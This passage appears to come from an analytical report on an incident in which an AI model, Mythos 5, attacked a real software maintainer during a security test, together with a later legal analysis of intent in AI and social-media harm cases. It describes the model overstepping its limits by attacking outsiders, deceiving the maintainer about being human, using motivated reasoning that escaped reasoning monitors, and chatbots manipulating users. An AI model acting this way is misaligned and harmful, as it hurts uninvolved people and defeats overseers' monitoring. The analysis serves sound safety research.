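| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | Edited the transcript to show that the developers were real | 95% |

AISI counted preparing for an attack as attacking. Even so, 25 out of 25 is a strong result, because if the clarifications had lowered the true rate to 88%, all 25 would have counted as attacks only about 4% of the time.

Mythos 5 attacked despite the clarifications, so either mistaking the maintainer for a simulation wasn't its whole reason or it didn't accept the correction. Järviniemi and colleagues looked into this by giving Mythos 5 the same edited summaries and asking it directly about the maintainer instead of letting it work. After about four clarifications, most of its answers stated that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked when working with the same information.

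Other models showed the same gap as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, Mythos 5 and two other Claude models, clearly attacked despite saying yes.

In both sets of replays, evidence of a real target made little difference once the attack had begun. AISI's replays are comparable to Anthropic's later ones, because in both, Mythos 5 had already approached the maintainer with a harmful request. Anthropic's early replays also show, as AISI's couldn't, that a thought about harm can prevent the attack if it comes early enough. Anthropic suggests that the attack acquires a kind of "momentum", which is a fair description of the numbers but doesn't explain them.

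### Did it still expect the attack to work?

One of AISI's 16 clarifications makes the result harder to interpret. AISI told the model that nothing in the test network used the maintainer's software, so attacking the project wouldn't lead to the flag. In the invented example, pressing would then be worth −1, because it would still waste the afternoon but have no chance of getting a flag. An agent that deceived people only to get the flag would have stopped, but Mythos 5 continued every time it got all 16 clarifications.

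Perhaps it didn't accept the note. When the researchers questioned it after every turn of these runs, it said more and more often that the attack would help with its task. But its answers may not reflect what drove the attack.

Mythos 5 may also have been following its own plan. The edited summary still listed an attack on the project among the next steps, alongside facts that made the attack pointless and wrong. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced the number of runs with an attack from 25 to three. Mythos 5 could therefore follow a direct instruction in the summary, but it seems to have been much worse at working out from the facts that it should stop. If it was mainly carrying out a list, the attack at that stage depended less on what it predicted the attack would achieve, and the case for model-level intent is weaker than at the beginning.

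Removing the attack from the list of next steps while leaving everything else in place would help separate these explanations. A more direct test of intent, following Ward and colleagues, would let Mythos 5 find the flag another way partway through the attack. If it then stopped pressuring the maintainer at once, that would be good evidence that it had been deceiving people to get the flag. If it kept pressing, something else would have to explain the pressure.

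### What the model's own reasons are worth

A model like Mythos 5 writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts, and investigators rely heavily on this text. Järviniemi and colleagues say they couldn't have understood the incident without it. Such text also misled people about a similar case.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real systems during other security tests, and said they appeared to have done so because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude had said. In one of those incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the same evidence one piece at a time, without the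 rest of the task, they were much more likely to treat each piece as a sign that the system was real.

Models don't write down everything that affects their choices, and what they do write may only justify a habit, as the life-coach chatbot's notes on Pedro may have. Their answers when questioned later have the same weakness. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

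Investigators may not be reading the model's own words. AISI first saw some of the reasoning as summaries, and 15% to 45% of the replays with summaries, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue. The original incident also contained such a refusal. Järviniemi and colleagues think these refusals came from a separate model that writes the summaries. If they're right, someone who read only the summary might conclude, from a sentence Mythos 5 didn't write, that it knew the attack was wrong and went ahead anyway.

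AISI's researchers collected 15 kinds of clearly faulty argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its responses, Mythos 5 pointed to a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, which it took as a sign that the target was planted. But plenty of human programmers use such assistants, so a file like this is about as likely to appear in a real project as in a planted one. Some arguments were circular, such as the claim that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because the exercise had to be solvable. Mythos 5 also sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake world, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

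All of the invalid arguments favored the conclusion that would let the attack continue, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model in the comparison. They became more frequent as the attack went on. The evidence mostly went against that conclusion. In 18 of 25 runs, a model that judged only the new observations found that they counted against any connection between the maintainer and the test. AISI calls this bias a form of "motivated reasoning", and Anthropic found a similar one in its own incidents.

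Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed Mythos 5's earlier attack, because its reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A monitor that looked only at Mythos 5's actions would not have seen that reasoning.

### The comparison with talking apes

A year before the incident, a group that included several AISI researchers had warned against reading too much into behavior like this. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) examined research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their makers don't share. They compared it to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe impressed her trainers by signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan, but she may simply have noticed some water and a bird. The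 psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that another chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to form sentences, but when he studied video recordings, he found that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made.

Summerfield and colleagues saw the same habits in research on scheming. It relied too much on striking anecdotes, often lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and used words such as "pretend" and "want" that went beyond the evidence. They also thought researchers lacked a clear theory of what scheming is.

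The story of the fake accounts is the kind of anecdote they had in mind, but AISI ran 225 replays for each model, which largely answers that objection. AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios with other targets to see whether the behavior went beyond one unlucky transcript. In these scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Four other models did so in 1% of runs or fewer.

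The replays also include controls. Mythos 5 ran both with no clarifications and with 16, and other models worked from the same summaries. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, so the summary alone doesn't make every model attack. Anthropic's drop in attacks from 83% to 13% needs one more control, because inserting any worried remark into a model's reasoning might interrupt its plan. The fairest comparison would be a worried remark of the same length about something else, such as running out of time. If that also prevented most attacks, concern for real people would explain little of the drop.

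AISI's definition of "motivated reasoning" only partly answers the objection to mental language. It defines the term as bad arguments that consistently favor continuing, which people can check for. But a model that has spent much of its training in simulated environments might assume that everything it meets is simulated, and so make one-sided errors regardless of its task. The increase in bad arguments during the attack counts somewhat against this explanation. A better test would reverse the scenario, allowing Mythos 5 to contact real volunteers but not simulated ones. If it then began to insist, on equally poor grounds, that the volunteers were real, its task would be biasing its conclusions. If it still called everyone simulated, it would just have a strong assumption.

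It would also help to have people judge the arguments without knowing the truth. AISI's researchers knew that the maintainer was real, and it is easy to overlook flaws in an argument whose conclusion is correct. Another Claude model, Opus 5, classified the responses, which isn't ideal in a study that compares Claude models with their competitors.

On the evidence so far, "scheming" would be the wrong word for this incident, because Mythos 5 was pursuing the goal that people had given it, and AISI thinks its bias was most likely toward completing tasks. Anthropic's phrase, "a severe form of dishonesty", is easier to defend because, whatever Mythos 5 believed about the maintainer, it told people that it was human, which was false whether or not they were simulated.

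### Better behavior in newer models

Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 behaved worst and that newer Claude models attacked far less. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped. AISI says the newer models may have behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs in the 100 scenarios, while newer Claude models raised it much more often. The evidence about Mythos 5 is therefore better than the evidence about its successors.

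GPT-6 Astra correctly identified the results it was seeing as fabricated in 89% of its runs. A skeptic can fairly object that attacking a target correctly identified as fake doesn't show a willingness to attack a real one. AISI replies that a model may make the same claim when it is wrong, as Mythos 5 did. OpenAI also found models claiming to be in a simulation in 0.76% of the internal work it checked, so the claim can't excuse an attack by itself. But this is more a reason for caution than proof of what GPT-6 Astra would do to a real person.

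### Fault among the people involved

Willison described the incident as AISI accidentally attacking other organizations while it ran a test with the safety filters off. His description leaves out the model's role almost entirely, and AISI's choices give it considerable support. AISI deliberately gave the agents access to the internet and turned off filters that block dangerous behavior in public products. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It also didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it didn't think models with safety training needed that instruction. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider these choices as models became more capable.

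If Mythos 5 intended to fool the maintainer, that doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic or AISI wanted it to. A person can train a system to complete difficult tasks and be appalled by how it completes one. The people responsible may still have been careless in training the model, testing it or giving it access to the outside world. They could be just as careless with a model that had no intentions, so Mythos 5's intent wouldn't excuse them.

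How to judge Anthropic depends largely on what it could have foreseen. It had published milder examples of the same faults, including one in which a model justified price-fixing in a business simulation after calling it unethical. But its checks before release had never included a security exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted way to solve it. That looks more like a gap in testing than a decision to accept the risk.

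The training might provide better evidence. AISI suspects that training favored models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. This would be an incentive in the sense used for Wren, but AISI hasn't seen the training data. Anthropic has, and found no single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in some reinforcement learning transcripts but didn't become more common as training went on, which is evidence against a direct incentive.

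Each organization had something to gain from blaming the other, so their admissions are more credible than their criticisms. They shared and discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams would be. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent review.

Since the incident, Anthropic has added to its pre-release tests a misconfigured exercise that has no permitted solution. AISI has committed to running such evaluations without internet access until it has stronger controls. If either organization dropped its precaution and another agent deceived a stranger, the deception could still be unplanned, but it would be much harder to argue that nobody had foreseen it.

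## What courts and the EU AI Act require

AISI and Anthropic could have been careless even though neither wanted a stranger to be deceived. American lawyers usually distinguish intent from carelessness using four levels of fault from the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws. Open Casebook lists them, from most to least serious, as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The table applies them to a manager at Wren's company.

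| Level of fault | What the manager did |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanted users to feel too guilty to leave |
| Knowledge | Was practically certain that guilt kept them there, and carried on |
| Recklessness | Saw a serious risk of this and ignored it |
| Negligence | Never saw the risk, although a careful manager would have |

Causing harm knowingly can be nearly as bad as causing it on purpose. In an example from LawShelf, Wilma blows up a plane to kill Fred and Betty, and 98 other passengers also die. She kills Fred and Betty purposely and the others knowingly, because she was sure the others would die but didn't want them to.

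Designed influence corresponds to purpose. Managers who keep an emergent influence act with knowledge if they know its cause, or with recklessness if they only suspect it. An emergent influence that nobody noticed may involve negligence or no fault at all.

### How sure a court must be

In most civil cases, the plaintiff must show that her claim is more likely true than not, which means a probability above 50%. Prosecutors in criminal cases must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The "clear and convincing evidence" standard falls between these two, and in California it requires showing that a claim is highly probable. Courts avoid giving percentages for the two higher standards.

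In the worked comparison for Wren, an internal document that named guilt as a goal raised the probability of design to about 0.85. That would be enough to win an ordinary civil case and might meet the clear and convincing evidence standard, but it shouldn't be enough for a criminal conviction. Under the assumption that staff often joke in memos, the probability was only 0.53, barely enough for a civil case.

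A plaintiff can usually win ordinary damages, which compensate her for an injury, by showing that negligence was more likely than not. Punitive damages are meant to punish a wrongdoer and discourage similar conduct, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3940. Punitive Damages* (2025), a standard jury instruction. To win them in California, the plaintiff must instead prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence.

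The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, defines "malice" as either intent to injure someone or despicable conduct with "willful and conscious disregard" for others' rights or safety. The word is misleading because a plaintiff doesn't have to prove an evil motive, as Advocate Magazine's *Punitive damages* explains. The definition therefore covers some harms that were designed and some that people knowingly allowed to continue, and a court can be sure of malice without knowing which kind occurred.

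Suppose the document about Wren dates from April, after the analyst's warning. The investigator then puts design at 0.25 and emergence at 0.74. If she is 90% sure that managers who hadn't planned the guilt knew about it and kept it, the probability that they either planned it or knowingly kept it is

0.25 + 0.74 × 0.9 ≈ 0.92

She thinks deliberate design is unlikely, but she may still have clear and convincing evidence of malice if the harm was serious and the conduct was bad enough to count as despicable.

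To win punitive damages from the company, she would also need to show that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct, authorized it, approved it afterwards, or knowingly employed an unfit person in conscious disregard of others' safety, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3294*. Showing that a junior writer secretly told Wren to sound hurt wouldn't normally be enough.

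### The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury was the first to decide a lawsuit over social media addiction. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley or K.G.M., had used YouTube since she was six and joined Instagram a few years later. She said compulsive use had worsened her depression and given her a distorted view of her body. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Google's YouTube and Instagram's owner, Meta, as defendants.

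Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore challenged features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the lawyers accused the companies of deliberately making the platforms addictive and of knowing that the platforms harmed young people.

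The jury didn't have to accept all of that. Jurors answered yes to all seven questions on the Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta. They found that Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. They also found that Meta failed to give an adequate warning, that a reasonable company would have given one, and that this failure was a substantial factor in her harm. They gave the same answers on the form for YouTube.

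In Question 3, jurors had to decide whether Meta knew or should "reasonably have known" that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors. A juror who thought Meta did not know but should have would also have answered yes, so that answer alone does not show that Meta knew. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) left out the second possibility when they wrote, in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, that the jury determined the companies "knew".

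The finding on punitive damages is stronger. On a separate *Verdict Form*, the jury found clear and convincing evidence that each company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". The jurors didn't have to say which. *Court Denies Motion to Overturn $6 Million Verdict*, from the Lanier Law Firm, which represented Kaley, replaces "or" with "and", so a reader would think the jury had found all three.

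Only nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each answer. Daily Journal reports that they split 10–2 on negligence and 9–3 on the damages and the companies' shares of responsibility. Because the jurors answered a single question about malice, oppression or fraud, the nine votes needed for a yes could in principle have come from six who thought Meta meant to injure children and three who thought it consciously disregarded the danger.

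The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of both to Meta, so Meta owes $4.2 million and YouTube owes $1.8 million. Neither amount matters much to such large companies, but there are about 2,000 related lawsuits. If Meta lost 2,000 cases and owed $4.2 million in each, it would owe $8.4 billion in total.

On June 9, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She rejected Google's argument, reported in MLex's *Google seeks new trial, judgment in Calif. social media addiction case* (2026), that there wasn't enough evidence for a jury to find malice, oppression or fraud by the clear and convincing standard. In passages quoted in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), she wrote of Meta's "willful and conscious disregard" for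 the safety of minors and found substantial evidence that YouTube put profits ahead of minors' safety. Her words about Meta match the part of the malice definition that doesn't require intent to injure. She was also deciding whether the jury had enough evidence for its conclusion, which is an easier test to meet than whether she would have reached the same conclusion herself.

Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube followed less than a week later. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that neither had yet set out its arguments to the appeals court. In October, Meta settled the second Los Angeles test case during jury selection, leaving Snap to face trial alone, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. A settlement is weak evidence of fault because a company that thinks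 it is innocent may still pay to avoid the risk of losing.

### Design, knowledge or growth

Most of the internal documents that reporters quoted are about growth. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) describes a 2015 email in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set a goal of increasing the time people spent by 12%. He testified that Meta no longer has such goals. A 2018 document said that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens", although Instagram's minimum age was 13. YouTube had aimed for a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016.

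These goals would make sense whether the companies wanted children to lose control of their use or just wanted more users. They are damaging mainly because of the ages involved. The "tweens" line suggests that people at Meta wanted to attract children the company officially excluded, but it doesn't show how they expected Instagram to affect those children.

Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice president, testified that the site "is not designed to maximize time" and that endless scrolling would be a failure, according to Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026). This is a sensible argument about scrolling, since someone who keeps scrolling hasn't found anything she wants to watch, but it doesn't explain autoplay, which keeps people watching even after they have found something.

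Zuckerberg asked why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience. The question is reasonable for most products, but people with a compulsion often keep doing something they no longer enjoy.

The evidence about beauty filters comes closest to showing that Meta knowingly kept a harmful effect. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reports that experts hired by the company said such filters contributed to body-image problems among young girls. Zuckerberg refused to remove them, calling removal "paternalistic". He told the jury that Meta had allowed the filters but chosen not to recommend them. A juror could see that as conscious disregard or as an honest compromise, but Zuckerberg couldn't plausibly deny having been warned.

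Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test of intention helps with the rest. Nothing in the quoted documents suggests Meta would have minded getting the same hours of Kaley's time without her becoming depressed, so her depression looks like a side effect. Compulsion is harder to classify. If someone at Meta expected a feature to add hours by making people unable to stop, the compulsion was a means to those hours, and means count as intended. A document recording that expectation would be far better evidence of intent than another growth target.

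One email seems to be such a document. In 2012, a YouTube employee wrote that the "goal is not viewership, it's viewer addiction". The email comes from a separate federal case. Newswav reports that John Harding, a YouTube vice president, said the notes were about an app for making videos, which had no viewers and which he wasn't sure the company ever released. Harding had an obvious interest in saying so, but the notes were apparently headed "iOS Creator App review", which supports his account. The email shows how at least one employee talked about success, but very little about why YouTube's main site works as it does.

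News reports can misstate even an accurate document. Michigan Public published two NPR reports that describe a Meta document about 11-year-olds differently. According to the February report, these children were four times as likely as older users to keep returning to Facebook. According to the March report, they were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps. The first comparison might suggest that younger children are more susceptible, while the second might only show that Instagram was more popular with them than competing apps.

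Some jurors relied on more than documents. One told reporters that Zuckerberg had changed his testimony "back and forth", according to The Standard. Inconsistent answers are a reason to distrust a witness, but they are weak evidence of what he knew years earlier, especially when the questions are about old emails.

The published evidence supports the claim that longer use was intended by design. For the harm to children, knowledge or conscious disregard is easier to defend than intent. The jurors saw many more documents than the press quoted, so they may have had better grounds for a harsher view.

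The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) says this was the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, which works out to 75,000 violations. A claim of misleading the public requires comparing what a company said with what it had reason to believe, so investigators can largely leave open how the harm began. At the New Mexico trial, Zuckerberg faced a Meta researcher's note that Facebook's average effect on well-being was "slightly negative". He replied that this wasn't the general consensus, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg downplays Meta's own research in New Mexico child safety trial*.

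### Objections from science and free speech

Meta's lawyer Paul Schmidt told the Los Angeles jury that scientists disagree about whether social media addiction exists, as Fortune (2026) reports. The companies also pointed to medical records indicating that Kaley had been abused at home, and noted that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube's data showed that she had watched its short videos for an average of about a minute a day since they appeared in 2020.

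Her lawyers called experts who described studies linking regular use to depression and anxiety. The lawyers also had to prove much less than the companies' argument implies, because a "substantial factor" doesn't have to be the only cause or even the main one. A child whose home life is miserable may be especially easy to harm. Average effects don't settle her case, since a product can greatly affect a few people even if it has little effect on most.

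But nobody can know how Kaley's childhood would have gone without Instagram. Unhappy children may use social media more because they are unhappy, which would produce the same link in the studies. The figure of a minute a day is a good argument against blaming YouTube's short videos, but it leaves out the rest of YouTube and the years before 2020. The jury judged one person's case on disputed evidence, so its finding is not scientific proof that social media is addictive.

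Other critics think the verdict punishes companies for publishing. AEI, a conservative think tank, argues that Kaley's lawyers avoided both Section 230 and the First Amendment by treating the platforms as defective goods rather than services that carry speech. When Google asked for a new trial, it similarly argued that likes, notifications and curated feeds are themselves speech (MLex, *Google pushes for new trial, judgment in Calif. social media addiction case*, 2026).

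Kuhl answered that the court had repeatedly told jurors to ignore content (Godoy, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*). She found evidence that YouTube's features would "maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction" whatever the videos were about (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). Before the trial, she had also ruled that a company isn't immune just because a feature like infinite scroll led someone to harmful content (quoted by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

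Her reply is convincing for notifications at three in the morning, which a company could stop sending without removing any posts. It is less convincing for personalized feeds. An endless feed wouldn't hook anyone without its content, and choosing what to show next is close to what an editor does. The appeals courts could reasonably treat these features differently, although the jury gave one answer for each platform as a whole.

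### Raine v. OpenAI and other chatbot suits

Section 230 probably gives a chatbot company less protection because the company's own model writes the replies. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They said ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts for months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. He had used GPT-4o, and in the month he died, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter users.

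The family amended its complaint in October 2025 to allege intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference. Its main evidence is a series of changes to OpenAI's written guidelines for its models. According to the amended complaint, ChatGPT was originally supposed to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, shortly before GPT-4o's release, OpenAI told the model to stay in such conversations instead of changing the subject or ending them. In February 2025, it removed suicide from its list of prohibited content and told the model to take care in risky situations. The family says Adam's use then rose sharply, as did the share of his messages about self-harm.

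The guidelines are better evidence than most growth memos because they are dated, concern the behavior at issue and come from people with authority. They show that OpenAI deliberately kept ChatGPT talking to people who mentioned suicide, but not why. A company might write such a rule because it wanted longer conversations, or because its advisers feared that a refusal would leave a desperate person feeling rejected. Records of the discussion behind each change would be much more informative, particularly any that mention time spent or warnings from staff.

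The timing of Adam's heavier use is also hard to interpret. He may have talked to ChatGPT more because the rules had changed, or because he was becoming more desperate. Comparing other users' activity before and after February would help distinguish these explanations, but only OpenAI has the data.

Conscious disregard would be enough for punitive damages in California, so the family would not have to show that anyone wanted their son to be harmed. Their claim of intentional misconduct is a more serious accusation, but it is also easier for OpenAI to deny.

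OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer of November 2025. It blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, which it said included bypassing safety measures, and said he had shown signs of suicidal thinking for years before he used ChatGPT. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These are mainly arguments about causation. If they succeed, intent won't matter, since OpenAI wouldn't owe damages for a death it didn't cause.

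The hundred referrals can support either side. They show that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to respond to danger, which counts against a wish to cause harm. They also suggest that the software repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation. The family says that OpenAI's automatic checks flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If no person read those flags, they don't show that any officer knew about him. They could still show conscious disregard if officers knew that such flags were accumulating for many users and decided that they should trigger no action.

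Later plaintiffs have often alleged lower levels of fault. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, accusing it of negligence in cases that include the death of a 15-year-old. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That is a direct defense against negligence, because even a careful company can't prevent harm it has no means of foreseeing.

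The eight states that sued OpenAI in October over ChatGPT's agreeableness filed separately, but they coordinated and share the same lawyers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints contain large identical passages. As evidence, the eight complaints are therefore worth little more than one, though they may become more valuable if the states obtain different records from the company.

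### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior. The prohibition applies even if no one has sued for damages. Because it covers effects as well as objectives, a regulator doesn't have to show that anyone intended the distortion.

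Although the word "purposefully" seems to require intention, the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret it as describing what a technique is designed or objectively suited to do. Under the guidelines, the prohibition can cover a system that learns to manipulate from its training data or from human raters' scores, even if its provider didn't intend it to. Williams and colleagues' life coach, which learned to validate vulnerable users, is such a system. The Commission's interpretation is close to the view of Klenk and other philosophers that manipulation doesn't require a human manipulator's intention. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret "purposefully" more strictly.

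The Commission gives the example of a wellness chatbot meant to promote healthy habits. If the chatbot exploits people's weaknesses and gets them to exercise without rest or water, it can violate Article 5 when serious harm is reasonably likely, even though the provider never intended it to behave this way.

Several other requirements still limit the prohibition. For Wren, a regulator would have to show that

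- it uses a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique
- the technique appreciably impairs users' ability to make an informed decision
- they consequently decide something they otherwise wouldn't have decided
- the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

Wren's guilt trips probably meet the first requirement. It's less clear whether they impair an informed decision, since a user who recognizes the sulking may know what she is giving up by staying. Twenty minutes of lost sleep isn't significant harm, but months of it might be, because the Commission considers how harms accumulate and how vulnerable the people are. Ordinary advertising and other lawful persuasion don't violate Article 5 by themselves.

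Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. It covers effects as well as objectives, and it doesn't require a manipulative technique. It might cover the customer-service assistant that used a poor customer's money worries to steer him from a $420 refund to a $150 voucher, but a regulator would have to argue that losing $270 harmed him significantly and that he wouldn't have chosen the voucher anyway.

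These prohibitions have applied since February 2025. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the Commission said that its AI Office, national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor would share enforcement, starting on August 2, 2026. Companies that make the most advanced models must also take measures against harmful manipulation, which is a useful obligation because it doesn't depend on a victim coming forward.

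The EU later added a prohibition with a much simpler test. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The wording on intimate images, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), doesn't mention an objective, a distorted decision or significant harm. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In a case like Grok's undressed photos, a regulator can start from the images themselves without settling whether weak safeguards were "a failure" or "a feature". Manipulation is harder to ban this way because the same sentence can be a guilt trip from one chatbot and a fair reminder from another.

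### Law without intent

The American and European approaches to intent overlap. Negligence doesn't require intent either, and Kaley would have won her $3 million in ordinary damages without the finding of malice. American courts use intent or conscious disregard mainly to decide who deserves punishment. European authorities must also consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent when they set a fine, so intent can raise the amount.

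A rule based on effects removes one reason for a company to stay ignorant of what its systems do. According to an article that Currier reposted, Meta's court losses show how internal research can become a liability, and Meta began restricting its research teams a few years ago, after Frances Haugen became a whistleblower. Other companies may conclude that it is safer not to do such research.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its chatbot seriously harms some users. If it does, the company expects to pay $30 million in ordinary damages, and another $30 million as punishment if the rule calls for it. A study that revealed any harm would cost $1 million, and a repair that prevented all of it would cost $40 million. These figures are invented, but they show how the rule can change the company's choice.

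| Rule for the extra $30 million | Never study the effect | Study it and repair any harm |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the company knew of the harm | $15 million | $21 million |
| For any harm | $30 million | $21 million |

The company saves $6 million by skipping the study if courts punish only harm it knew about, but saves $9 million by doing the study if they punish any harm. Courts can reduce the incentive to stay ignorant, while still requiring knowledge, by treating a deliberate refusal to investigate as conscious disregard. But this requires proving why the company didn't investigate, which could be as hard as proving intent.

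Dropping the intent requirement also has drawbacks. A careful company can be punished for an effect it couldn't have foreseen, and a company that expects this may withdraw a useful product, such as a chatbot that nags people to quit smoking. The public may also take a finding against a company that didn't expect the harm as proof that the company planned it. After a verdict that combined "knew" and "should have known" in one question, reporters turned "should have known" into "knew". A rule that never separates the two would invite the same mistake.

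Under a rule based on effects, most of the difficulty is in proving the effect. A regulator doesn't need a memo showing intent, but it still has to show what users would have decided without the system's influence, and transcripts of Wren sounding hurt won't be enough for that. The best evidence is often the company's own A/B tests, so the regulator should request those results before requesting employees' emails.
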